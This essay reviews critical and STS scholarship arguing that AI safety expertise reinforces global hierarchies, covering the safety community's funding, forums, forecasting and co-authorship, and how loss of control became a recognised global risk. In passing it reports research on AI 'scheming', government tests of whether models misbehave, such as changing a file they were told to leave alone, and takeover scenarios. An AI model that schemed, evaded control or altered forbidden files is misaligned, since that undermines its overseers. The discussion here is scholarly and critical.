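# Critiques of AI safety as a social project: how safety expertise can reinforce global hierarchies

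## What the critique claims and the ideas it rests on

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Much of it concerns severe harm from very capable systems, including human extinction. Some scholars, mostly from critical political theory and from science and technology studies (STS), now study the field as a social project as well as a technical one. STS examines how scientific knowledge and technology are made and gain authority. These scholars ask who decides which dangers from AI count as global, who may define those dangers and act on them, and whether these arrangements strengthen states and companies that are already powerful.

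In a conference abstract, *Technologies of the planetary future*, the political theorist Apolline Taillandier (2024) argues that AI safety expertise makes the planet the relevant scale for AI development and political intervention. Because action on that scale requires unprecedented coordination, she writes, this expertise contributes to "destabilising and consolidating existing global hierarchies". Her material dates from the early 2010s onwards and includes technology scenarios, risk-assessment tools, moral theories and mathematical models of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. She also disputes the common view of AGI as a human-centred project, arguing that non-human life, resource depletion and the long-term habitability of the cosmos are central themes of this literature.

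The two verbs in her conclusion suggest opposite things, and the abstract doesn't include the evidence behind it. Taillandier's curriculum vitae (2024), dated September, lists talks on "containing superintelligence" going back to 2019 but no published article under the abstract's title. Two of her other publications provide some of the missing evidence.

In their 2024 essay *Cosmos-Politanism*, Bell and Taillandier trace transhumanism (the pursuit of radical human enhancement through technology) from the 1920s to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that the need to prevent humanity's destruction overrides the usual moral prohibition on violating national sovereignty. Later he imagined a "singleton", a single decision-making entity at the highest level with the power to enforce treaties. Both ideas unsettle the existing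 order of states. In 2020, however, he and two co-authors argued that anyone who dislikes sudden shifts in wealth and power should want continuity. Bell and Taillandier find a conservative implication in this argument, that preserving today's balance of power may make the transition to advanced AI more stable and that redistribution can come afterwards. They conclude that this future reproduces "the organizing principles of the current international order", though they grant that the 2020 argument is more complex than its conservative side. Their evidence is Bostrom's writing, which cannot establish whether governments and companies behave as it suggests.

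In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) study effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has funded a good deal of AI safety research. Their AI case draws on 46 interviews from an earlier project and 15 new ones. They argue that people in the movement define "global subjects", such as the global poor or future people, and in doing so define "what counts as global problems". But interviewees disagreed about priorities, and the movement challenged established experts while still relying on elite universities and their credentials.

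### Two meanings of AI safety

The scope of the critique depends on what "AI safety" covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish two meanings. Under the broad one, the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. Work on biased algorithms, privacy or misinformation therefore belongs as fully as work on AI-assisted terrorism. Under the narrow one, the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems.

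Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that many researchers say they accept the broad meaning of AI safety but use the narrow one in practice. Wikipedia's entry, for example, defines the field in terms of harmful consequences in general, then adds that it is particularly concerned with existential risks. The two authors' evidence is mostly definitions, mission statements and forum posts, so it shows how researchers talk better than it shows how the field hires or spends money. This way of talking still matters because, as they point out, a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and whom officials regard as an expert.

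Only that last effect matters to the critique. If officials ask for advice on "safety" and mean it in the narrow sense, they will invite a specialist in runaway AI rather than one in discriminatory welfare software. The ambiguity can also mislead critics, because a charge that is true of the narrow community may not be true of the broad field, which includes many of their own allies.

Safety means very different things in two American texts that Wang (2024) compares in *Contesting AI Safety*. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, it includes protection from discrimination and bias. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, aimed to prevent mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", meaning something that different communities can share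 without agreeing on its definition. This looseness makes cooperation possible, but Wang is troubled that it also lets a trade measure against China, such as export controls on chips, pass as a safety measure.

Adopting the broad meaning would answer only part of the complaint. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, so even the broad field leaves them out. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, made a similar point about a speech in which US Vice President Kamala Harris counted threats to individuals and communities as safety problems. Although the speech was inclusive, Chen thought it still tied policy to the goal of "safe AI". *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) keeps the word "safety" but broadens it to include socioeconomic and environmental harms alongside existential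 ones, and adds that some risks fall disproportionately on poorer countries.

Lazar and Nelson (2023) put an early and much-repeated form of the critique in their title, *AI safety on whose terms?* Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson is a former acting director of the White House science office. They wrote in *Science* while Britain was putting £100 million into an AI taskforce and preparing an international summit, and while large companies were reportedly investing in safety research and cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that such an approach places the risks of a technical system within the larger social systems to which it belongs.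 Lazar and Nelson took the potential dangers of advanced AI seriously and wanted better AI safety, but they objected to the terms on which a few institutions were starting to address those dangers.

### Ideas from outside AI

Most of the critique's vocabulary comes from older work on climate, pollution and arms control. Its central idea is co-production, which Jasanoff (2004) defines in *States of Knowledge* as the proposition that the ways people know and represent the world are inseparable from the ways they choose to live in it. Clark Miller's chapter in the same book covers a standard case, climate science. While scientists treated climate as the sum of many local weathers, it was a matter for local and national bodies. Once they described it as one planetary system, global institutions made sense, and those institutions sponsored more research on the planet as a whole. Taillandier makes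 the same kind of claim about the planetary scale of AI safety.

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck supplied a more combative idea. He argues that modern societies produce large dangers through their own successes. In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society*, he writes that threats "are not 'things'", so people struggle over how to define them. He calls the rules and powers that decide those struggles relations of definition, which settle what counts as a risk, what counts as proof and who is responsible. Suppose four factories on one river discharge the same poison, and the law requires a sick resident to prove which of them caused the illness. The resident will lose, and each factory will have obeyed the rules. Beck calls this "organized irresponsibility". He adds that a risk seldom harms the people who benefit from it.

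A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared vision, backed by institutions, of a technological future and the good or bad society that goes with it. Taillandier and colleagues find one in the movement for cultured meat, which is meat grown from cells. Its supporters hope for cheap meat and for a society where a being's moral standing depends on its capacity to feel pain, whatever its species. Investors and charities fund the technology because of both hopes.

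The political scientist Peter Haas set out the standard definition of an "epistemic community" in 1992. It is a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes and standards for judging evidence, and want a particular kind of policy. The atmospheric scientists who warned about the ozone layer in the 1970s and 1980s are a well-known example. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) records that Shazeda Ahmed applied the term to AI safety at a Stanford workshop in November 2023.

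International hierarchy, finally, means a lasting inequality among states or firms in authority, resources or the power to set rules. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty established one in law. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and it requires every other member to forgo nuclear weapons. A rule can be unequal in this way and still make the world safer, as many people think the treaty has.

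### The argument in four premises

With these terms in hand, the critique can take the form of an argument with four premises:

1. A small, closely connected group supplies much of the expertise on the dangers of advanced AI.
2. That group influences which harms count as global, through choices that evidence alone does not settle.
3. The resulting definitions assign authority, money and access.
4. The outcome favours states and firms that are already ahead, and favours them more than the likely alternative would.

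If all four hold, AI safety reinforces global hierarchies, whatever its practitioners intend.

The critique's first premise is about social ties, and geography is only weak evidence for it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk. Of the 211 whose region it reports, 167 came from North America or Europe and two from Africa. But people on the same continent may never have met, and the panel was wider than the AI safety community in the narrow sense, since 80 of the 272 counted the centralisation of power and the unfair distribution of benefits among their areas of expertise. Testing the premise requires evidence about who trains, funds and cites whom.

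The second premise, that evidence leaves some questions open and somebody's values settle them, has the most theory behind it. Jasanoff (2020) writes in *No Funeral Bells* that facts used in policy rest on "prior choices of which experiential realities matter". Taillandier and colleagues interviewed a graduate student in computer science who had doubted the arguments for AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how much the welfare of possible future people should count. No experiment could have answered that question. Evidence still matters a great deal under this premise, since it bears on what AI systems can do and how they fail.

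Global health shows how a definition can affect where money goes, as premise 3 requires. In the early 2000s, health campaigners began to group dengue, leprosy, schistosomiasis and other infections as "neglected tropical diseases" to attract donors. According to Taillandier and colleagues, these diseases share a position in health politics but no common biological mechanism. Max Dalton, an effective altruist researcher, later counted malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS as neglected too, and the charity Giving What We Can used his work to justify its rankings. At the Stanford workshop, Marie-Therese Png, an Oxford researcher, made the corresponding claim about AI, that power determines what people recognise as a risk. She argued that the concentration of power in a few companies and governments leaves people in the Global South out of the assessment of systems that depend on their cheap labour.

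The argument then depends on its last premise, because only that one concerns who gains. In the ozone case, expert influence over a global danger led to a settlement that was, by the standards of treaties, considerate of weaker countries. A fairly small community of scientists persuaded governments that certain refrigerants and aerosols endangered the whole planet, and its findings led to binding rules. Yet the Montreal Protocol of 1987 gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and richer countries later paid into a fund to help them.

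Premise 4 is also a comparison, and critics do not always say what they are comparing against. American companies would hold a large lead in AI even if nobody had ever studied its dangers. To show that safety expertise reinforces the lead, a critic has to say what would probably have happened without that expertise. Rules that burden the leaders may narrow the gap compared with an unregulated race, but the same rules may seem to favour incumbents compared with regulation centred on workers, consumers and minorities, or with a treaty negotiated with every government.

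### What the argument leaves aside

The four premises don't imply that the risks are imaginary. Jasanoff presents co-production as a way to avoid both natural determinism, the view that nature alone dictates what people know, and social determinism, the view that society alone does. Warming was still real after climate acquired global institutions. Critics of Beck complain that he wavers between treating risks as real and treating them as constructed, and some writing on AI does the same. The argument doesn't need to waver, because a danger can be real while the group that describes it gains authority from the description. The size of the danger therefore has to be judged separately from whether the group gained authority and whether the right people are in charge.

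The argument does not require bad faith either. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru (2022) went further than the four premises, writing that the movement's ideology was driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to spread harmful systems. That is still a claim about effects, and she called the connection with safety ironic. Safety researchers have also supplied arguments against the outcome critics fear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats AI risks as global, much as Taillandier would predict, and concludes that coalitions are often better placed to deal with them than single companies or countries. It also rejects the picture of AI as a race between great powers.

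A more surprising argument for wider participation comes from technical AI safety research. Valenzuela and Harding report a mathematical result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell about an agent who cares about several independent features of the world but can include only some of them in a machine's goal. Under mild assumptions, the machine will eventually make things arbitrarily bad by the agent's own standards, because it sacrifices the omitted features to increase the ones in its goal. Hadfield-Menell then let each feature stand for what a different person cares about. On this reading, people whom the designers leave out are actively harmed, as well as missing the benefits. Members of the audience replied that the conclusion may fail where the features depend on one another, as they often do in real systems.

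Writers on geopolitics often make a different claim, that AI itself concentrates power. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) describes the growing geopolitical influence of AI companies and cites scholars who call it a new form of empire. *AI World Order* (2025) finds that AI strengthens surveillance states and large technology firms but also gives small groups new tools. Those effects come from chips, data, talent and sales. The critique of AI safety concerns the authority that comes from defining danger. A company may have that authority in addition to its computers, and a poor country might in principle acquire it without them. A chart of Nvidia's revenue or of American data centres is therefore evidence about AI and power, but it is evidence about AI safety only if someone can trace part of the advantage to a definition of risk and to a rule, grant or invitation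 that followed from it.

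## The AI safety community as a network of experts

The fullest study of the group in the first premise is *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published in *First Monday* in 2024. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that as a graduate student at Berkeley she used to notice people from this circle at AI events, when they were tightly clustered and not quite mainstream. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, later imprisoned for fraud, was giving large sums to their causes through his FTX Future Fund, and she wanted to see what effect the money would have.

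The researchers, then all at Princeton, began by identifying the research, fellowships, community groups and new institutions that donors were funding. They also described what came out of this funding and read the founding texts behind the ideas. A talk notice from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, pairs the study with a second project on the daily work of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography, but the method Ahmed (2023) describes in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* is closer to mapping a field from its funding. This method finds the people whom donors connect but misses experts who never applied for a grant, such as a security engineer at a university. The study can therefore show how the funded network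 operates, but not what share of all expertise on AI risk comes from it.

The editors of the special issue in which the paper appeared told Hendrix that the contributors reviewed one another's work, because several had struggled to get their papers published elsewhere, where reviewers thought them too negative or too sweeping. This is awkward for a paper that criticizes a literature as insular, and more distant reviewers might have been better.

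Ahmed and her colleagues distinguish two similar terms. They use "epistemic community" to mean a community with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Haas's definition is stricter because it also requires members to want a particular kind of policy. "Epistemic culture", a term from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, refers to the practices through which a group makes knowledge and passes it on. The second term helps them account for a fact that would otherwise weaken their argument. By 2023, a growing number of people were entering AI safety with no attachment to effective altruism or to longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Ahmed argues that these newcomers still have to pass through institutions which those ideas shaped. Someone who has never read Bostrom may still learn the subject in a training programme, and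 look for work on a job board, that his readers set up.

### How the network recruits, judges and persuades

The first of the study's four sites is the web forums and career advice through which many people join the community. A student who reads *Superintelligence* and looks for others with the same worries can find them on the Effective Altruism Forum or on LessWrong, a forum popular with rationalists, who use probability theory to try to reason better. The careers charity 80,000 Hours can then point the student to a job. It ranks problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and AI safety scored well on neglectedness because so few people worked on it. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the podcast Overthink, Ahmed says the charity's job board has come to include posts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. The charity carries ideas into companies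 and government by sending people to work there.

Most of the recruits the researchers noticed had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. Campus clubs still bring in students. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania.

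On the forums, personal trust often takes the place of peer review. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a researcher joins the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, by winning "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. An independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his new team told the outlet that it was "just so much easier" to deal with someone he already knew. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, once listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at ordinary machine-learning conferences, including that everybody they wanted to talk to was already working with them. The forums are fast, free to read and often produce detailed discussion, but a stranger starts at a disadvantage even with good evidence.

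Forecasting, the second site, supplies a kind of evidence about systems that do not exist yet. Organisations pay forecasters to predict when a model will reach a given score on a benchmark. If a model reaches it early, Ahmed writes, some in the field take this as a sign that AI is advancing faster than the work to make it safe, and conclude that safety research needs more money. The premise that models reach these scores earlier than forecast has held up rather well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an exercise from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI experts and forecasters with excellent records underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems. But nobody can build a track record of forecasting AGI itself, and predicting a mathematics score accurately is little help in estimating the chance of catastrophe.

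Politicians pick up such numbers easily. Hendrix recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer tried to get everyone at one of the US Senate's forums on AI to give a "p(doom)", the community's slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. Ahmed describes new polling organisations that measure how many people believe AI will kill everyone, and pass the results to journalists and officials.

Research papers, the third site, reach people who never visit the forums. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, is unusually frank about how research can change a field. It recommends building good datasets and benchmarks, because these turn a vague aim into a task that many others can take up. It also recommends starting safety work early, so that the work has "founder effects", and having tools and ideas ready for a crisis, since it agrees with an economist's remark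 that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change. Its framework includes a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, on which researchers explain how a paper reduces existential risk, but they don't have to say whether existential risk is the right measure. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) includes a completed sheet in its appendix, which suggests that automated forecasts could eventually assist Congress and regulators, and so make conflict and the weaponisation of AI less likely.

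Climate scientists also build shared datasets and brief parliaments, and nothing about this strategy is improper. The more serious doubt is about how AI safety researchers judge their own results, and some critics raise it because they share the field's worries. A paper quoted in Transformer examines the evidence for "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. It compares this evidence to the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language read too much into what they saw. The paper attributes most of the claims about rogue behaviour to "a small set of overlapping authors" and calls for stricter experiments. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code that would require researchers to publish their materials and document their tests, so that outsiders can challenge them.

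Prize competitions reach furthest beyond the network, because entrants only have to accept the organisers' framing of the problem. Prize pools reached as much as $1 million, and the researchers saw a trend towards holding the contests within academic computer science conferences. Some grants had a similar effect. The FTX Future Fund paid for a few computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and Ahmed says they thought of this as an ordinary grant and didn't ask about the project behind it.

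Jacob Metcalf, one of the special issue's editors, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits also spend directly on politics, including $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. Ahmed added that members of the forums have advised one another to play down the link with effective altruism. If so, officials may not know where the policy advice they receive comes from. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, sees the community's influence in a Senate roadmap that has a section on safeguarding against AI risks, though, as his title indicates, he considers its impact uncertain.

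The study's evidence is weakest on political influence. Ahmed points to similarities between the community's ideas and official texts, such as the treatment of computing power in President Biden's 2023 executive order. These similarities are consistent with influence, but also with security officials reaching the same view independently. Drafts, minutes or interviews with the people who wrote the order could distinguish between these explanations.

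### What co-authorship can show

If the network is as closed as Ahmed's account suggests, co-authorship should show some trace of it. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller looked for this in the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, used a language model to remove irrelevant matches, and kept 6,442 papers. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They classified authors the same way, based on all their papers, and built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

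Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, calculated as the share of co-author links that join two people of the same kind. They found 83.1%, whereas random pairing between the two pure groups, safety and ethics, would give about half. However, this figure leaves out links to mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller also report 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, which agree with 83.1% only if those links do not count. For every link between the two groups, there are then about 2.77 links within safety and 2.14 within ethics, so 4.91 of every 5.91 links, or 83.1%, are within a group. The two pure groups do keep apart, but 51% of the regular authors in the network were mixed and belonged to neither.

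Roytburg and Miller also write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections. In their results, however, the 5% refers to authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains between the safety and ethics groups. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the share was still 86.4%, so nearly all of that concentration comes from a few people who write with many others, whatever their subject. Better evidence of a real divide is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

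Premise 1 is also about closeness among safety researchers, which their distance from ethics researchers doesn't establish. The study counts 9,634 pure safety authors before it drops those with a single paper. This is not a small group, and it probably includes many security or robustness specialists who have never used LessWrong. The study also leaves out preprints, company reports and forum posts, where the safety community in the narrow sense publishes much of its work. Such data may miss political influence entirely, because two people can brief the same minister for years without writing a paper together.

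### Who pays, and where they work

Funding is better evidence of a close connection. The best-known funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which has close ties to effective altruism. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to organisations and individuals "navigating transformative AI". Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the outlet was criticising a community that funds it. The same small group of donors supports much of the training of new researchers, including MATS, which pairs beginners with mentors. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's.

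Government funding may have overtaken philanthropic funding around 2023. Britain committed £100 million (about $125 million) to its AI taskforce that year, while Coefficient Giving's total works out at roughly $100 million a year if it covers about two years. The comparison is rough because it sets one government's commitment against one donor's grants and excludes companies' spending on their own safety teams. American agencies have been slower. Transformer finds that they have limited interest in alignment research, and Ahmed says that philanthropies helped create the National Science Foundation's pool of about $20 million. Public money would weaken premise 1 if it brought in other experts, but less so if officials hired from the existing network.

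Paul Christiano's appointment as head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation followed the second pattern. He had worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, began as a project. He is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, and METR has hired former staff of that funder and of 80,000 Hours. Transformer wrote about these ties while Christiano held the government post, and the people it interviewed generally thought that everyone handled such conflicts of interest in good faith. Still, the funder, the tester and the public body have close personal ties, and a company's former employees work at two of them.

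According to Transformer, most of the field is based in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues often live together, date and argue online with the same few people. Two of the field's main centres, Berkeley and San Francisco, are 13 miles apart. Hendrycks blames Anthropic's leaders and allied grant-makers for the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, which he thinks is "misguided". He directs a safety organisation himself, so his criticism is also evidence that people within the community disagree about its research trends.

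### A space between fields

*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, instead describes AI safety as a "space between fields", a trading zone where universities, AI firms, non-profits and governments collaborate and exchange resources without having to share aims. It examines how researchers in a sample of technical experiments make speculative dangers tangible, for instance by building a small version of the problem or by proving that a behaviour can occur. It also maps collaboration in a selected set of safety publications and finds that people with mixed credentials connect academia with industry. Finally, it analyses job advertisements, in which employers have to describe candidates for work that has not yet been fully defined.

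The paper's abstract gives no figures for how many such people there are, but it explains more easily than Ahmed's account how a field full of newcomers can hold together without shared beliefs. A researcher who can publish at an academic conference and also knows how a company tests its models is useful to both sides, whatever that person thinks about the far future. On this view, the vagueness of "AI safety" makes the exchange possible, and the paper rejects the idea that it is a sign of immaturity or deception. Premise 1 would then rest more on well-placed intermediaries than on a movement.

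Richard Ngo, an insider who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking" in his July 2024 essay *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. He meant that it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power. His examples include raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, and preferring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants. Ngo did not accuse anyone of selfishness, and he accepted that no group achieves much without some power. But he argued that this community seeks power more than most advocacy groups do, because its members care so much about effectiveness, feel such urgency and concentrate on elites. Outsiders cannot inspect members' motives, so they resist behaviour that looks the same to them as self-interested power-seeking.

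Ngo's comparison with other advocacy groups is his impression, and he measured nothing to support it. An industry lobby might well look worse by the same test. Still, his list resembles the practices Ahmed found by tracing grants, and he wrote as someone who wanted the community to succeed.

### Is it too divided to count as one group?

Some people who know the field would object that its members disagree too much to be treated as a single actor. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 specialists, many of whom held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But more of them opposed that view than expected, and the field seemed more split than an outsider might infer. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how large each camp is. Ahmed herself told Overthink that the community is "very divided" on regulation and that not all of the people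 she interviewed identify as effective altruists. Some members want to halt development until proper safeguards exist, and she observed that this faction is not particularly well funded. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a gap between the community and the wider public, in which AI safety insiders condemned a violent attack that some ordinary opponents of AI celebrated. The article suggests that the community may have invited such trouble by raising the alarm before it had built a broad coalition.

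The objection succeeds against the stricter version of the claim, because Haas's ozone scientists wanted controls on particular chemicals and the AI safety community has no policy that its members support in the same way. The objection is much weaker against the looser version. Economists disagree about interest rates but agree on what a respectable model looks like, so a government that consults only economists will hear a real debate within narrow limits. AI safety researchers can disagree just as sharply while reading the same forums and applying to the same donors. Ahmed's worry about a "monoculture" concerns those limits, though she raises it as a question about the future and does not claim to have found one.

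The phrase "much of the expertise" is a bigger difficulty for premise 1, because governments were listening to AI researchers before the narrow community had much money or standing. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reports that several thousand AI researchers signed the Asilomar principles of 2017, an early statement on beneficial AI, and that the wider research community contributed to more than 30 national and international AI strategies. Its list of new research centres includes both the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a home of alignment research, and the AI Now Institute, where Ahmed later held a position. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) still described AI safety as a nascent community without a conference of its own. Officials could get advice on AI from people outside the narrow community, and they still can.

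Premise 1 is therefore too broad, and it is false if it covers every kind of harm from AI. A narrower version, limited to catastrophic risk from advanced AI, is well supported. Since about 2022, a closely connected core in the United States and Britain has supplied much of the research and testing on this risk, and a few donors have paid for a large part of it. It is less certain that the core is still small, because applicants and public money have been arriving quickly. Its size will matter less to the critique than whether newcomers keep using the existing definitions of danger once they have jobs and budgets.

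## How some AI harms come to count as global risks

Before newcomers to AI safety can inherit a definition of danger, someone has to write it and win official standing for it. The critique's second premise is that this involves choices that evidence alone does not settle. Loss of control is a good test of this premise. The term covers situations in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot reliably stop them, with human extinction as the worst case. Over several decades, writers described it in scenarios, researchers assigned probabilities to it and built small versions of it in laboratories, and companies and governments added it to their risk lists and rules. These steps did not follow a neat order, and some official warnings came well before the best evidence.

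### A scenario and a probability

The scenario goes back to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to improve itself could set off an "intelligence explosion". In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) critically re-examines two 2025 publications, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He finds that both rely on the same chain of reasoning, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. Researchers can test parts of this chain, for instance by measuring whether models speed up AI research or pursue aims that nobody gave them. But they cannot establish by measurement that this future deserves a detailed story and a slow loss of workers' bargaining power does not.

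In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared the stories that three rival camps tell about AI, using one programmatic text from each as an example of a sociotechnical imaginary. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represented people worried about extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represented accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represented critics of present-day AI. They asked what future society each text described, who would win and lose in it, what part science played, and how far people could still change course.

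MIRI expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments create a global "off switch". Andreessen expects abundance unless regulators get in the way. DAIR expects AI to deepen existing injustice unless the communities it affects can reshape or refuse it. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three treat the future as nearly fixed, with their own remedy as the only way to change it. They also find that MIRI's remedy would give power to central technical bodies, Andreessen's to entrepreneurs and DAIR's to marginalised communities.

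The three camps propose different remedies even though they are looking at much the same technology, which supports premise 2. The charge of determinism is less convincing, because almost any warning, including a flood warning, takes the form "this will happen unless we act", which leaves people something to do. One text is also weak evidence for a whole camp, and Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not explain how such ideas reach policymakers.

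Attaching a probability to a scenario gives it another kind of authority. The best-known figure comes from a survey of machine-learning researchers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports that the median respondent saw a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. The survey is good evidence of what those researchers answered, but their estimate of the actual chance has no more of a track record than forecasts of AGI do.

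*AI going rogue?*, a literature review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, examines, among other things, how far such numbers have spread through academic writing. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic journals for work on AI and existential or catastrophic risk. They found 233 results and were left with 81 peer-reviewed papers after removing duplicates and papers that only touched on the subject. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper. They looked at its definitions of AI and risk, its treatment of time and probability, and its discussion of the money, hardware and institutions on which AI depends.

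They found that calculations of dates, thresholds and probabilities were "very widespread". They argue that such figures convey precision and impartiality, and so turn the writers who use them into "experts" on the future. Almost none of the papers discussed chips, investment, ownership or politics. One exception compared AI beyond human control to a corporate economy that already manipulates people to earn a return on capital. Another argued that physical limits and scarce resources would slow the growth of machine intelligence.

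The review is useful on how numbers confer authority, though its authors describe this pattern without counting how often it occurs. They acknowledge that their databases leave out part of the field. Blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, so a sample of journal articles misses many of the texts that safety researchers read. They conclude that these futures are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible paths that policymakers must prioritise. That goes beyond what their method can support, because a paper may ignore the supply of chips and still be right about what happens once the chips arrive.

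Even a perfectly measured probability would not settle how much risk is acceptable. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) recalls that NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure on the space shuttle, while its engineers put the real chance at about 1 in 100. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit for a technology that might threaten the species. The survey's 5% is 500,000 times higher. Even if the researchers had exaggerated a thousandfold, the risk would be 500 times Price's limit. But a government that put great weight on the lives AI might save could accept the same estimate and set a much higher limit.

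### A laboratory result, a list and a threshold

Laboratory tests can tie part of a scenario to observable behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, distinguishes testing what a model can do from testing whether it will misbehave given the chance. It considers the second kind of test much harder and "still nascent", and has tried some of its methods on three Anthropic models in simulated scenarios. Such a test can show how a model behaves under stated conditions, and another team can repeat it. But the researchers still choose which temptation to build, which safeguards to leave on and what to call the result. If a model changes a file it was told to leave alone, researchers can observe the change, but calling it "scheming" adds a theory about why the model did it.

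Officials and companies also need lists of AI risks, such as the AIR taxonomy, which sorts risks using eight government policies and 16 company policies. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) checked this taxonomy against the harms that journalists report. They collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by national news outlets in 27 countries. A language model found 16,312 articles that reported negative effects and summarised each effect. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand, and the model then sorted the rest.

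Sixteen of the categories they needed were missing from the taxonomy, including environmental harm, authoritarian uses of AI, overreliance on AI, and problems of structure and power. This fits the critique fairly well, since a list made from government and company policies left out harms that governments and companies might cause. But the taxonomy also left out existential risk, which should have been among the first entries if official lists had simply followed the safety community's priorities.

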